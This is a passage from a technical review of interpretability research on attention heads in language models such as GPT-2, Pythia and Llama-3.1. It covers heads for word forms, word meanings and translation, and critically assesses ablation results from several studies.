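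Head 26.6 in Pythia 6.9B is a more direct example of a head that depends on earlier ones. Chughtai and colleagues found that it attends only to the words "plays the sport of", yet promotes "basketball" when the subject is Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it is David Beckham. When they stopped those words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player, so an earlier head must have moved information about the player to those words. They think this information includes the sport itself, which would make head 26.6 a clear case of reading out. But the player's identity alone would be enough if the head's weights linked it to a sport.

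Changing a fact by editing an MLP doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there. Geva and colleagues point to a finding by Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing weights in places other than those where earlier methods had located it.

The evidence fits a combination of the two readings better than either alone. Early layers identify the subject and bring in many related words, and a head's weights favour one type of related word. How much of the link to a particular answer is stored in each part probably varies between facts. The case for storage in heads is strongest for the capitals of well-known countries and much weaker for facts about individual people, where the heads' mappings can rest on clues such as "van". Scoring every head with and without the first MLP would show how much that layer contributes to each relation.

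## Linguistic relations: word forms and word meanings

Three of the eight linguistic relations change a word's grammatical form (comparatives, superlatives and past tenses), and two link words by meaning (antonyms and synonyms). The table shows how many heads pass the 15 per cent threshold for each relation, with the best head's relation score in brackets where Elhelo and Geva report it.

| Model | Comparative | Superlative | Past tense | Antonym | Synonym | Pronoun | Compound | Homophone |
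|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 45 (0.88) | 23 (0.54) | 15 (0.28) | 12 (0.38) | 7 (0.21) | 14 (0.58) | 1 (0.17) | 0 (0.02) |
| Phi-2 | 47 | 23 | 27 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 (0.77) | – | 17 (0.81) | 11 (0.64) | 3 (0.36) | 13 (0.63) | – | 0 (0.05) |
| Pythia 12B | 28 (0.95) | – | 28 (0.54) | 15 (0.60) | 7 (0.35) | 16 (0.50) | – | 0 (0.07) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 (0.60) | 10 (0.59) | 8 (0.73) | 5 (0.37) | 1 (0.17) | 8 (0.57) | 2 (0.21) | 0 (0.08) |
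| Llama-3.1 70B | 25 (0.57) | 21 (0.67) | 18 (0.81) | 11 (0.62) | 2 (0.27) | 12 (0.33) | 5 (0.39) | 2 (0.16) |

Word-form relations generally have more heads than word-meaning relations, but the best head for a word-meaning relation sometimes scores higher than the best head for a word-form relation. In Llama-3.1 70B, the best antonym head gets 62 per cent of its list right, more than the best comparative head. In GPT-2 xl, the best antonym head scores 38 per cent and the best past-tense head 28 per cent. Synonyms, however, are low on both measures, with at most seven heads in any model and no score above 36 per cent.

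Many heads also suppress word forms. Phi-2 has 29 heads that lower the score of an adjective's comparative and 21 that lower the score of a verb's past tense. In Pythia 6.9B, one head suppresses 82 per cent of the past tenses, about as many as the best head promotes. No model has more than two heads that suppress synonyms.

### Why comparatives have many heads and synonyms few

MAPS accepts only one target per pair. This probably lowers synonym scores the most. It affects antonym scores less, because many words have one conventional opposite, and it matters little for comparatives.

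Comparatives also have the advantage of a shorter list. GPT-2 xl's list has 48 comparatives, so a head that promoted the same ten for every adjective would score 21 per cent and pass. Promoting ten fixed words would score only 9 per cent on the 112 past tenses and 6 per cent on the 154 synonyms, assuming no two pairs share an answer. Some of the 45 comparative heads in GPT-2 xl may therefore promote comparatives in general in response to any adjective, without matching each adjective to its own form. The best one scores 88 per cent, so it cannot work this way. In Llama-3.1 8B, even the best superlative head scores 59 per cent, below the 64 per cent that a fixed set of 25 superlatives could score.

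A head receives a vector, not a string of letters, so irregular spelling need not make mapping "eat" to "ate" harder than mapping "ask" to "asked". The difficulty depends on whether the relation changes the vectors of different words in a similar way. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita estimated one matrix for plurals in GPT-J that turned "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women", as well as "society" into "societies".

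The single-token rule limits the comparatives to words like "bigger" and excludes phrases like "more obscure", so only the most uniform part of the relation remains. The rule cannot explain the low counts for synonyms, because their lists still have 142 to 154 pairs.

### Pronouns, compounds and homophones

The best pronoun heads score between 33 and 63 per cent, so none promotes every pronoun for every noun. But a head could reach the 15 per cent threshold by promoting the same pronoun for every noun, if that pronoun is the answer often enough.

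Few heads map words to their compounds, and their scores are low, perhaps because "wall" could lead to "wallflower" as well as "wallpaper". Some heads perform a similar task, completing word fragments, but the compound relation starts from a whole word.

Only two heads in Llama-3.1 70B pass for homophones, each with 16 of 103 pairs, the minimum needed to meet the threshold. Mapping "sea" to "see" requires information about pronunciation, which a model trained on text can learn only indirectly, and ordinary text seldom requires it. A head in the same model suppresses 31 per cent of the homophones. This head may be responding to spelling, since pairs such as "steal" and "steel" are also spelled similarly.

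### Separating a word's form from its meaning

The vector for "boat" contains information about boats and about the word itself, including that it is English, lower-case and singular, and starts with "b". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of attention heads to separate these two kinds of information in Llama-2 7B.

They started from two groups of heads that copy earlier words in a text. Token induction heads copy the exact token, and concept induction heads copy a word's meaning. For each group, Feucht and colleagues took the 80 highest-ranking heads and added up their value-output matrices:

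L = Σ W_VO(h), summed over the 80 heads h

Multiplying a word's vector by L gives what those heads would write if they all attended to the word. The concept version of L should keep mostly the word's meaning, and the token version mostly its form.

They then repeated the old word-analogy test on the transformed vectors. For each word, they ran the model on a short phrase such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the vector x at the last token. The analogy succeeds if

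x(Athens)L − x(Greece)L + x(China)L

is closer to x(Beijing)L than to the transformed vector of any other word in the test. On analogies like this one, the concept version of L raised accuracy from 47 per cent with the original vectors to 80 per cent. It also worked best for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The token version worked better for many changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

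Analogies between singular and plural nouns worked with either version, but analogies between verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only with the token version. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because the verb ending mostly marks agreement with the subject and does not change the verb's meaning. The number of a noun affects both its form and what it refers to, so plurals do not fit a strict division between morphology and meaning.

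Comparatives, superlatives and adverbs such as "amazingly" are exceptions, because neither selected group did better on them than the sum of all the model's heads. This is awkward for the idea that word forms have their own subspace, because MAPS finds more heads for comparatives than for any other linguistic relation. One possible explanation for the result on comparatives is that "bigger" differs from "big" in meaning as well as form, since it compares two things.

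The subspaces are also less distinct than the name suggests. With 80 heads, L has full rank, so it does not strictly remove any dimension of the vector. Feucht and colleagues reduced it to 256 of 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy, but they do not report how much the 256 dimensions for meaning overlap with those for form. The test is also easier than MAPS, because it ranks only the words in one task, not the whole vocabulary.

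The experiment gives good evidence that copying heads extract form and meaning to different degrees. It does not show that separate heads compute morphological and semantic relations, because the heads in both groups copy words rather than converting "big" into "bigger" or "hot" into "cold".

Opposites failed for a mathematical reason. For the analogy to work in both directions, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step from "impossible" to "possible":

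x(impossible) − x(possible) = x(possible) − x(impossible)

This holds only if the two vectors are identical. A value-output matrix does not have this limitation, because it can multiply a vector as well as shift it. If one dimension of the vector distinguished "possible" from "impossible", a matrix could map each word to the other by reversing the sign of that dimension and leaving the others alone. The antonym heads that MAPS finds could work this way, although Elhelo and Geva did not examine how their matrices produce the mapping.

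### Past tense by adding a vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, attribute changes of word form mainly to MLPs. They tracked GPT-2 medium's leading prediction from layer to layer as the model answered questions after one example. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the leading prediction was "Poland" at layer 18, and the output of the MLP in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw".

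They saved this output and tested whether it would turn any country into its capital. Their prompts gave no hint of the task. For example, one repeated "table mug free China" several times, so that the model was about to predict "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. They did the same with one vector for past tense and another for capitalizing words, as in "silver" to "Silver".

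The right answer reached first place for 53.5 per cent of words in upper-casing and 21.3 per cent of countries, but only 7.8 per cent of verbs. The past-tense vector still had a consistent effect, raising the correct form from about seventh place to third for regular verbs and from about sixth to third for irregular ones. This supports the view that irregular spelling is not the main difficulty.

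To test whether the model needs its MLPs, Merullo and colleagues removed them from the top layer down. They compared questions whose answer the model had to capitalise with questions whose answer it could copy unchanged. Removing 24 MLPs from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1 per cent, when the answer needed a capital letter, and by 17 points when the model could copy it. They found a similar pattern for capital cities but did not run this test on past tense.

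They suggest that attention heads first copy the source word to the last position, and the MLPs then transform it. A past-tense head, as MAPS describes it, would perform both steps by attending to "ask" and writing "asked". The two mechanisms can coexist, and their importance probably differs between models. In GPT-2 xl, from the same family as the model that Merullo and colleagues studied in detail, the best past-tense head scores only 28 per cent, the lowest of the five models with reported scores. In Llama-3.1 70B, the best one scores 81 per cent on raw embeddings, without any MLP. When Merullo and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-J, upper-casing still worked well, but the effects on past tense and capital cities were weaker.

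Vector addition also seems to work only for relations that pair each word with one answer. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the two-stage process when the model linked animals to their kind, people to their nationality or countries to their language. Yet GPT-2 xl has 50 heads that map countries to languages, so heads may handle some relations that a single added vector does not.

Xia and Kalita reached a different conclusion about morphology. In GPT-J, multiplying a word's vector by one matrix per relation reproduced the model's own prediction in 90 per cent of cases across 14 morphological relations, compared with 40 per cent for other relations. Adding a constant vector after the multiplication raised these figures to 95 and 61 per cent, but adding a constant vector alone failed to reproduce morphology.

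The disagreement may come from where the researchers added the vector. Xia and Kalita added it to the word's vector in an early or middle layer and read off the answer directly, so the addition had to replace most of the model's computation. Merullo and colleagues added theirs in the last layers, when the source word was already the leading prediction. A constant shift may be enough for the final step even if it can't replace the whole computation.

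The 90 per cent figure also overstates how well the matrix forms words. A prediction counts as a success if its first token matches the model's, and long words often begin with a token for the stem. Copying the stem would therefore count as a success whenever the model's answer started with it. For nouns in "-ness", the matrix's top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases, the stem alone in 35 and something else in 6. Because of preprocessing problems, Xia and Kalita also left out two of the relations most relevant to MAPS, comparatives and one of the antonym relations.

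### Word forms in other languages

English marks the past tense on the verb, but Chinese uses the same form for past and present. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used this contrast to find which components of Qwen2-0.5B, a small multilingual model, change a verb's form. They gave the model prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in both languages. The right continuation is "walked" in English and the unchanged verb in Chinese.

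Head 21.3, which copies the verb, was often active in both languages, while head 19.4, which promotes past-tense forms, was often active only in English. The MLPs also helped mark the tense in English but not in Chinese. Past tense in this model therefore involves both a specialised head and MLPs, which supports a combination of the accounts above. The evidence is limited to 62 English verbs with regular past tenses and their translations, and the model's first choice was correct in only 58 per cent of the English cases and 26 per cent of the Chinese ones.

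Xia and Kalita tested plurals in Llama-7B in eight languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words by adding several endings. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone matched the model's prediction in 56 per cent of cases, and the matrix with an added constant in 68 per cent. For the relation between things and their colours, the figures were 19 and 70 per cent. The contrast between form and meaning therefore extends beyond English, although the matrix alone was much less accurate here than on English morphology in GPT-J.

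A head can also help choose a word form without producing the form itself. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in a model and traced the output of head 7 in layer 13 to individual neurons in later MLPs. One neuron, in layer 17, activated only when the subject was plural, and then promoted plural verb forms in several languages other than English. MAPS could miss a head with this role, because the head's output only has to signal to the neuron that the subject is plural.

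### Choosing a word's sense

"Lamb" refers to food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and to an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the heads that help a model distinguish such senses. They used Pythia models saved at many points during training to see when the heads developed.

They tested the models on RAW-C, a set of sentence pairs for which people rated how closely related the two uses of a word are. They used the 504 pairs with ambiguous nouns, because in these the word that settles the meaning comes before the noun, where the model can attend to it. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun, then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings these distances explained. The final figure was 15 per cent for the 14-million-parameter model and 52 per cent for the 410-million-parameter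 one, compared with a benchmark of 64 per cent based on agreement between people.

In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 (3.1 and 3.2) began to attend from the noun to the preceding adjective at about the time the model improved on the test. By the end of training, head 3.2 put an average of 76 per cent of its attention on that adjective, which might only mean that it attends to whatever word comes before. Rivière and Trott found that both heads attended more strongly to the adjectives than to preceding words in general, though only head 3.2 still did so at the end of training. But when they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.2 attended mainly to "of", while head 3.1 still attended to "friendly". Neither head generalised well to sentences in which a verb determined the meaning. In the larger model, several heads attended to the informative word despite both kinds of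 change.

Rivière and Trott then either set the heads' query and key weights to zero or restored their values from the first step of training. With these weights at zero, a head still writes to the residual stream, but its attention no longer depends on the words. In the smaller model, zeroing heads 3.1 and 3.2 lowered performance, measured as a percentage of the original, by 21 percentage points more than zeroing two other heads in the same layer. When the early weights were restored instead, the difference was 33 points. In the larger model, altering six heads had a very small effect on average and none in the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads there do overlapping work.

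These heads use context to select a word's sense. A sense head attends from "lamb" to "marinated" and changes the vector at "lamb", but it need not promote any particular word. An antonym head, by contrast, attends to "right" and promotes "wrong". Sense selection could still affect which antonym is promoted, because the opposite of "right" is "left" when the word refers to a direction. MAPS has only one row of scores for "right", whatever its sense, but in a running model, earlier heads may already have added the intended sense to the vector that an antonym head receives.

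## Translation between languages

One of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, also matches words across translations. They gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, French and German, one after another. In the French and German versions, the head attends back to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. At the German "größte" ("largest"), for example, the next word is "Tempel", so the head should attend to "temple". Its attention jumps around in the earlier sentences because the languages differ in word order and the number of tokens per word.

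On repeated random tokens, this head attends like an ordinary induction head. Its score for attending to the right token is 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a layer-21 head that Olsson and colleagues chose as an example of literal copying. But its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the layer-21 head, so it does much less to promote the exact token it attends to. It also doesn't always raise the score of the correct word in the translated sentences. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first.

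They offer two explanations for why one head does both literal copying and translation. The head may follow a general rule of finding the most similar earlier passage and promoting what came next. When the passage is an exact repeat, this rule produces literal copying. Or the head may copy whatever earlier layers have put in the vector it attends to. If those layers give "temple" and "Tempel" similar vectors, the head can pass on the shared meaning without storing word translations itself.

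No one has confirmed either explanation by tracing the head's computation. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against explaining such heads by the mechanism known from two-layer models, because researchers classify heads in large models only by their behaviour.

### How to find heads that copy meaning

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for one set of heads that copies tokens and another that copies meanings. They found the token and concept induction heads used in the word-analogy experiment described earlier.

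Their method relies on words that span several tokens. The name of a bird, "waxwing", becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should promote only "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. The test has four steps:

1. Write a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the sequence and add "w".
2. Make a second prompt in which other random tokens replace the whole first half, including "waxwing".
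3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace one head's output just before the final "w" with its output from the first prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The concept copying score of a head h is the average increase over a set C of 1,024 names and other terms:

score(h) = (1 / |C|) Σ [P(c₂ with h patched) − P(c₂ without patching)]

where c₂ is the second token of the term. To find token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens instead of real terms and measured the probability of the first token.

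The two scores identify largely different heads. Across all heads, the scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3 8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". This makes sense if earlier layers collect the meaning of the whole word at its last token. A few heads, such as 11.2 in Llama-2 7B, act partly as token heads and partly as concept heads.

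The increases are small. The strongest concept head in Llama-2 7B, head 14.1, raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next head. A head could also pass this test by copying a list of tokens without using their meaning, but the largest effect on the second of two random tokens was at least three times smaller in every model, which is evidence against that explanation. Removing the heads provides stronger evidence.

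### Translation without copying, and copying without translation

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten foreign words, then the English translations of the first nine, and asked for the tenth. Similar lists tested synonyms, antonyms, capitalisation and exact copying. Each task had 1,024 prompts. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output on ordinary text. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B.

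| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Each removal spares the task that the other harms, so general damage to the model can't explain this pattern. The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by token or by meaning.

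With 32 token heads removed, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied. Llama-2 7B changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line, but the other models' versions of the code were wrong.

The division is less clear in the other model families. Removing the token heads from Pythia 6.9B also harmed its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that Pythia's two kinds of copying may not have fully separated because it was trained on much less text, 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. In OLMo-2 7B, removing the concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens.

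Removing the concept heads from Llama-2 7B harmed translation less when Feucht and colleagues used only French words that are single tokens, possibly because token heads help with such words. This is relevant to Elhelo and Geva's results because their translation lists contain only single-token words.

### Changing the word or the language

If concept heads copy meaning, their output should work in any language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues used one prompt where Llama-2 7B translates "niño" ("child") from Spanish to Italian, and another where it translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They moved the concept heads' outputs from the last token of the first prompt to the last token of the second. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". The intervention worked best with about 80 heads, or 8 per cent of the model's heads.

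Other heads affect the output language. Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment with function-vector heads, which signal the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. When they moved these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2 7B translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

This evidence is weaker than the result for concept heads. The same intervention failed to make the model answer in Italian when the outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt were inserted into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. English is the main language of these models, so disturbing the signal for Russian might simply make the model fall back on English. The two groups of heads also overlap, since the head with the highest concept copying score in both Llama models is the strongest function-vector head.

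Patching whole residual-stream vectors gives more evidence that models choose the output language separately from the word. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of one translation prompt and inserted it at the same layer of another. In their example, the first prompt asks for "book" in Italian and the second for "lemon" in Chinese. Inserting a vector from layers 0 to 11 left the answer as the Chinese for "lemon". A vector from layers 12 to 16 changed it to the Italian for "lemon", and one from later layers changed it to the Italian for "book". The last position therefore encodes the output language in earlier layers than the word, which matches the order that Agarwal found for relations and countries.

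Dumas and colleagues also averaged the vectors for one word over prompts in several languages. When they inserted the average into a prompt with a different output language, the model produced the word in that language. This suggests that the vectors share a meaning that is not specific to one language. However, Feucht and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who argue that the shared representation is biased towards English for some tasks.

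### Few translation heads in the weights

Elhelo and Geva used MAPS to look for a different kind of head, one that turns an English word directly into a foreign word. For English to Spanish, they found three such heads in Llama-3.1 8B and ten in the 70B model. For English to French, they found none in the 8B model and two in the 70B model.

The counts could easily change, because the lists have only 34 and 32 pairs. The best French head in the 8B model gets four pairs right, one short of the threshold. Some targets are also ambiguous. The French for "cat" is "chat", but in the mostly English text these models learn from, that token usually refers to a conversation.

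A head that copies meaning could pass this test without translating into Spanish in particular. For example, a head that promoted every Llama-3.1 token for "water", including "Wasser" and "agua", would be scored as correct on (water, agua). In the 8B model, none of the three heads that pass the Spanish test also passes the French one. This is some evidence that they favour Spanish, but not strong evidence, because the word lists are short and the best French score is just below the threshold. Comparing the scores that these heads give to "agua", "eau" and "Wasser" would be a better test.

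MAPS can also miss heads that a model needs for translation, because later layers may have to combine a concept head's output with the chosen language. The 80 heads in the patching experiment and the three Spanish heads are therefore counts of different things, and they come from different models.

### Heads tied to one language

A head can matter for Spanish without mapping any English word to a Spanish one. It might help the model read Spanish text or keep its answer in Spanish. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, looked for heads that matter for only one language, aiming to remove those for languages a user doesn't need.

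One study used the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, Cohere's model for 23 languages, and switched off 384 heads in its upper layers one at a time. With each head switched off, the model answered 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Switching off some heads changed accuracy only in English, others only in Hindi, others in both languages and others in neither. Sometimes switching off a head improved accuracy.

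Naufil concludes that the model has both language-specific and language-agnostic heads, but one of his examples shows why the effect of removing a single head is hard to interpret. A passage about uranium describes insoluble compounds as the more serious hazard, and the intact model answers correctly. Removing any one of eight heads, spread over layers 20 to 32, changes the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". The intact model was probably already close to giving this wrong answer, so a small disturbance was enough to produce it. The eight heads are unlikely to share a special role in this question.

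A few such borderline questions in one language could make a head look specific to that language. One changed answer moves accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and the study makes 768 comparisons with the intact model, so some one-sided differences would appear by chance. Repeating the test on a second set of questions would show which heads keep their label. Naufil also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that the most important heads in a dedicated translation model were much the same across language pairs.

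### Heads that find clues in the context

Some words have no single translation. English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention heads that help a model use this kind of context, covering 50 phenomena, including gender, formality and inflection, in four models and four language directions.

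Maka and colleagues' test presents a correct translation alongside versions with one wrong word, such as "sie" instead of "er". The model succeeds if it gives the correct version the highest probability. To see whether a head can help, they force the head to put 99 per cent of the ambiguous word's attention on the clue and check whether accuracy rises.

Testing changes in attention for every head and every possible link between a word and a clue takes thousands of runs, even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers use gradients to estimate how a small change in attention would affect the gap between the right and wrong words, then run the full test only on the most promising heads. This reduces the computation by more than 96 per cent. The ranking is useful but imperfect, scoring between 0.45 and 0.68 across the comparisons on a scale where 1 means that every helpful case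 comes before every unhelpful one.

Some heads improved accuracy when they attended to any of several kinds of clue. How much attention a head normally gave a clue did not reliably predict the head's effect on accuracy. Maka and colleagues take this as a sign that several heads do overlapping work. Their intervention changes where a head attends but not its value-output matrix. A head that helps in this test may only carry a noun's gender to the position where the model chooses a pronoun, without translating anything.

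### Whether translation is a relation of its own

The evidence suggests that the Llama models translate mostly by copying a word's meaning, while other components set the output language. Researchers can change the output word's meaning without changing its language, and can at least sometimes do the reverse. Removing the concept heads makes the models worse at producing synonyms and antonyms as well as translations, so these heads do not specialise in translation.

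Keeping meaning separate from the output language can also work within the limits of a single head, whose output depends only on the vectors it attends to. A head that always wrote "gato" for "cat" would help with only one output language. Aya-23's 23 languages have 506 translation directions, and a shared meaning with a separate language signal could handle all of them without separate heads for each direction.

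The Spanish heads show that a head's weights can still contain part of a direct mapping for common words. English to Spanish is therefore a relation in Elhelo and Geva's sense. It is not known whether Llama-3.1 uses those heads to translate, or whether they would favour Spanish on a longer list.

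## What the model loses when a relation's heads are removed

Elhelo and Geva ablated the heads that score highest for a relation to test whether a model needs them. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97 per cent to zero. In both Llama-3.1 models, accuracy on pronouns stayed at 98 per cent.

### How the test works

The test covers 13 of the 20 relations and every model except Phi-2. Each relation has one prompt, which Elhelo and Geva filled in with each source word on the relation's list. For capitals, the prompt is "The capital of ⟨s⟩ is". For comparatives, the prompt has two examples ("lovely" to "lovelier" and "edgy" to "edgier"), then a new adjective followed by an arrow.

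The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the model's heads by their relation score.
2. Set the output of the top head to zero at the last position of the prompt, and measure how often the model still gives the right target.
3. Do the same with the top two heads, the top three and so on. Stop when accuracy reaches zero, when no head with a score above zero is left, or at a limit of 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B).

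The heads still work at all other positions. In "The capital of France is", a capital head can no longer write at "is" but can still write at "France".

Elhelo and Geva compared removing a relation's heads with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the rest of the model, averaging the results of five random removals. They also tested how removing the relation's heads affected up to five control tasks for other relations. A control relation had to share fewer than 15 per cent of the target relation's heads, and the intact model's accuracy on the control and target tasks had to differ by less than 20 percentage points.

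### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy in per cent with all heads working and with the relation's heads removed. A dash means the model had no word list for the relation or scored below 10 per cent with all heads working.

| Category | Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Copying | 99 → 69 | 100 → 7 | 100 → 68 | 100 → 6 | 97 → 68 |
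| Algorithmic | Name copying | 76 → 0 | 100 → 3 | 100 → 24 | 100 → 13 | 99 → 5 |
| Algorithmic | First letter | 18 → 16 | 100 → 0 | 91 → 34 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 92 |
| Algorithmic | Last letter | – | – | – | – | 92 → 76 |
| Algorithmic | Next year | 53 → 0 | 73 → 0 | 92 → 0 | – | – |
| Knowledge | Capital | 88 → 0 | 97 → 0 | 97 → 0 | 89 → 22 | 84 → 29 |
| Knowledge | Language | 96 → 8 | 97 → 8 | 100 → 8 | 98 → 49 | 96 → 90 |
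| Knowledge | Superclass | 71 → 32 | 78 → 37 | 78 → 39 | 74 → 66 | 79 → 76 |
| Knowledge | Company | 40 → 8 | – | – | 54 → 51 | 67 → 64 |
| Linguistic | Comparative | – | 52 → 0 | 91 → 20 | 98 → 91 | 98 → 85 |
| Linguistic | Pronoun | 71 → 53 | 68 → 37 | 88 → 46 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 98 |
| Linguistic | Past tense | 40 → 18 | 43 → 3 | 22 → 4 | 70 → 27 | – |
| Translation | English to Spanish | – | – | – | 94 → 97 | 91 → 85 |

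Removing the heads for capitals has the most consistent effect, with large losses in accuracy in all five models. Removing random heads never lowers accuracy on capitals by more than 3 percentage points. Across all relations, random removal lowers accuracy by more than 11 points only once, for comparatives in Pythia 6.9B, where accuracy falls from 52 to 25 per cent.

The category of a relation doesn't predict how much the model loses. Among knowledge relations, Llama-3.1 70B loses most of its accuracy on capitals but little on languages. Among algorithmic relations, it loses nearly all of its accuracy on name copying but keeps most of it on first letters.

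Some of the smaller changes in the Llama models come from only one or two answers. The Spanish list has 34 pairs, so the rise from 94 to 97 per cent in the 8B model is one more correct answer, and the fall from 91 to 85 per cent in the 70B model is two fewer. For companies, each model gets one fewer product right out of 39.

GPT-2 xl has a word list for comparatives but no result, which under Elhelo and Geva's rules means that the intact model got less than 10 per cent right. Yet 45 of its heads pass the test for comparatives, so having heads with the right mapping is evidently not enough for the model to succeed on a given prompt.

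### How many heads the test removes

The removed heads are those that score above zero, not only those that pass the 15 per cent threshold. A head scores above zero if it gets just one pair right, so the removed set can be much larger than the set that passes. The table gives some examples, with accuracy in per cent in the last three columns. The figures for control tasks are averages.

| Model | Relation | Heads that pass | Heads removed | Target task | After random removal | Control tasks |
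|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | Superclass | 17 | 99 | 71 → 32 | 70 | 71 → 41 |
| Pythia 12B | Comparative | 28 | 150 | 91 → 20 | 82 | 92 → 63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Capital | 5 | 19 | 89 → 22 | 91 | 87 → 87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Copying | 2 | 150 | 100 → 6 | 100 | 95 → 91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | First letter | 15 | 150 | 100 → 2 | 100 | 96 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Capital | 26 | 118 | 84 → 29 | 85 | 93 → 94 |
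| Llama-3.1 70B | Copying | 1 | 250 | 97 → 68 | 97 | 97 → 75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | First letter | 19 | 250 | 100 → 92 | 100 | 94 → 89 |

Because 148 other heads were removed along with the two that pass the threshold, the copying result for Llama-3.1 8B is weak evidence about those two. Capitals are a better test in the same model, since only 19 heads were removed, less than 2 per cent of the total, but 14 of them are below the threshold. Elhelo and Geva ran the model after each additional removal but report only the final accuracy, so their tables don't show how much of the loss comes from the five heads that pass.

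For capitals in GPT-2 xl, the procedure stopped after removing 38 of the 60 heads that pass, because accuracy had reached zero.

The limits also make the two Llama models hard to compare. For first letters, 150 heads were removed from the 8B model, or 15 per cent of its heads, and 250 from the 70B model, or only 5 per cent. The 70B model reached its limit, so it may have had many more heads with some ability to produce first letters.

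### Relative and absolute losses

Elhelo and Geva report each loss as a percentage of the original accuracy. For Pythia 12B, they say removing relation heads lowers accuracy by at least 32 per cent on the target tasks and at most 33 per cent on the control tasks. The 33 per cent loss is a drop of one percentage point, from 3 to 2 per cent, on the control task for past tense. The next-largest control loss, 32 per cent, is a drop of 29 points, from 92 to 63 per cent, on the control task for comparatives.

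Accuracy on the past-tense task itself falls by 84 per cent in Pythia 12B, but this is a drop of only 18 points because the intact model got just 22 per cent right. Accuracy also varied across the five random removals for this task, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

### Losing the relation or losing the examples

In ten of the 13 prompts, the model has to recognise the relation from examples and then apply it to a new word. If some of the removed heads help with recognition, accuracy will fall even though the model could still apply the relation.

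This can't explain the losses on capitals, languages and superclasses, whose prompts contain no examples. For the other relations, the control tasks can test the explanation if they use examples too. Elhelo and Geva don't name the control tasks, but their selection rules limit the possibilities. For copying in Llama-3.1 8B, the intact model was accurate enough on only two tasks without examples, capitals and languages, for them to qualify, so at least one of the three control tasks must have used examples. Average accuracy on the three fell only from 95 to 91 per cent, so the model had not lost its general ability to learn from examples.

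The first-letter result is less clear. By the same reasoning, at least three of its five control tasks used examples, and their average fell from 96 to 67 per cent. Removing these 150 heads may have damaged in-context learning as well as spelling. The prompt also complicates the result, because it shows words spelled out in full ("cat" to "c, a, t") instead of asking for the first letter alone.

Seven results have no control task, including those for copying, languages and past tense in both GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The only comparison for these seven is with random heads.

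### Which heads make a fair comparison

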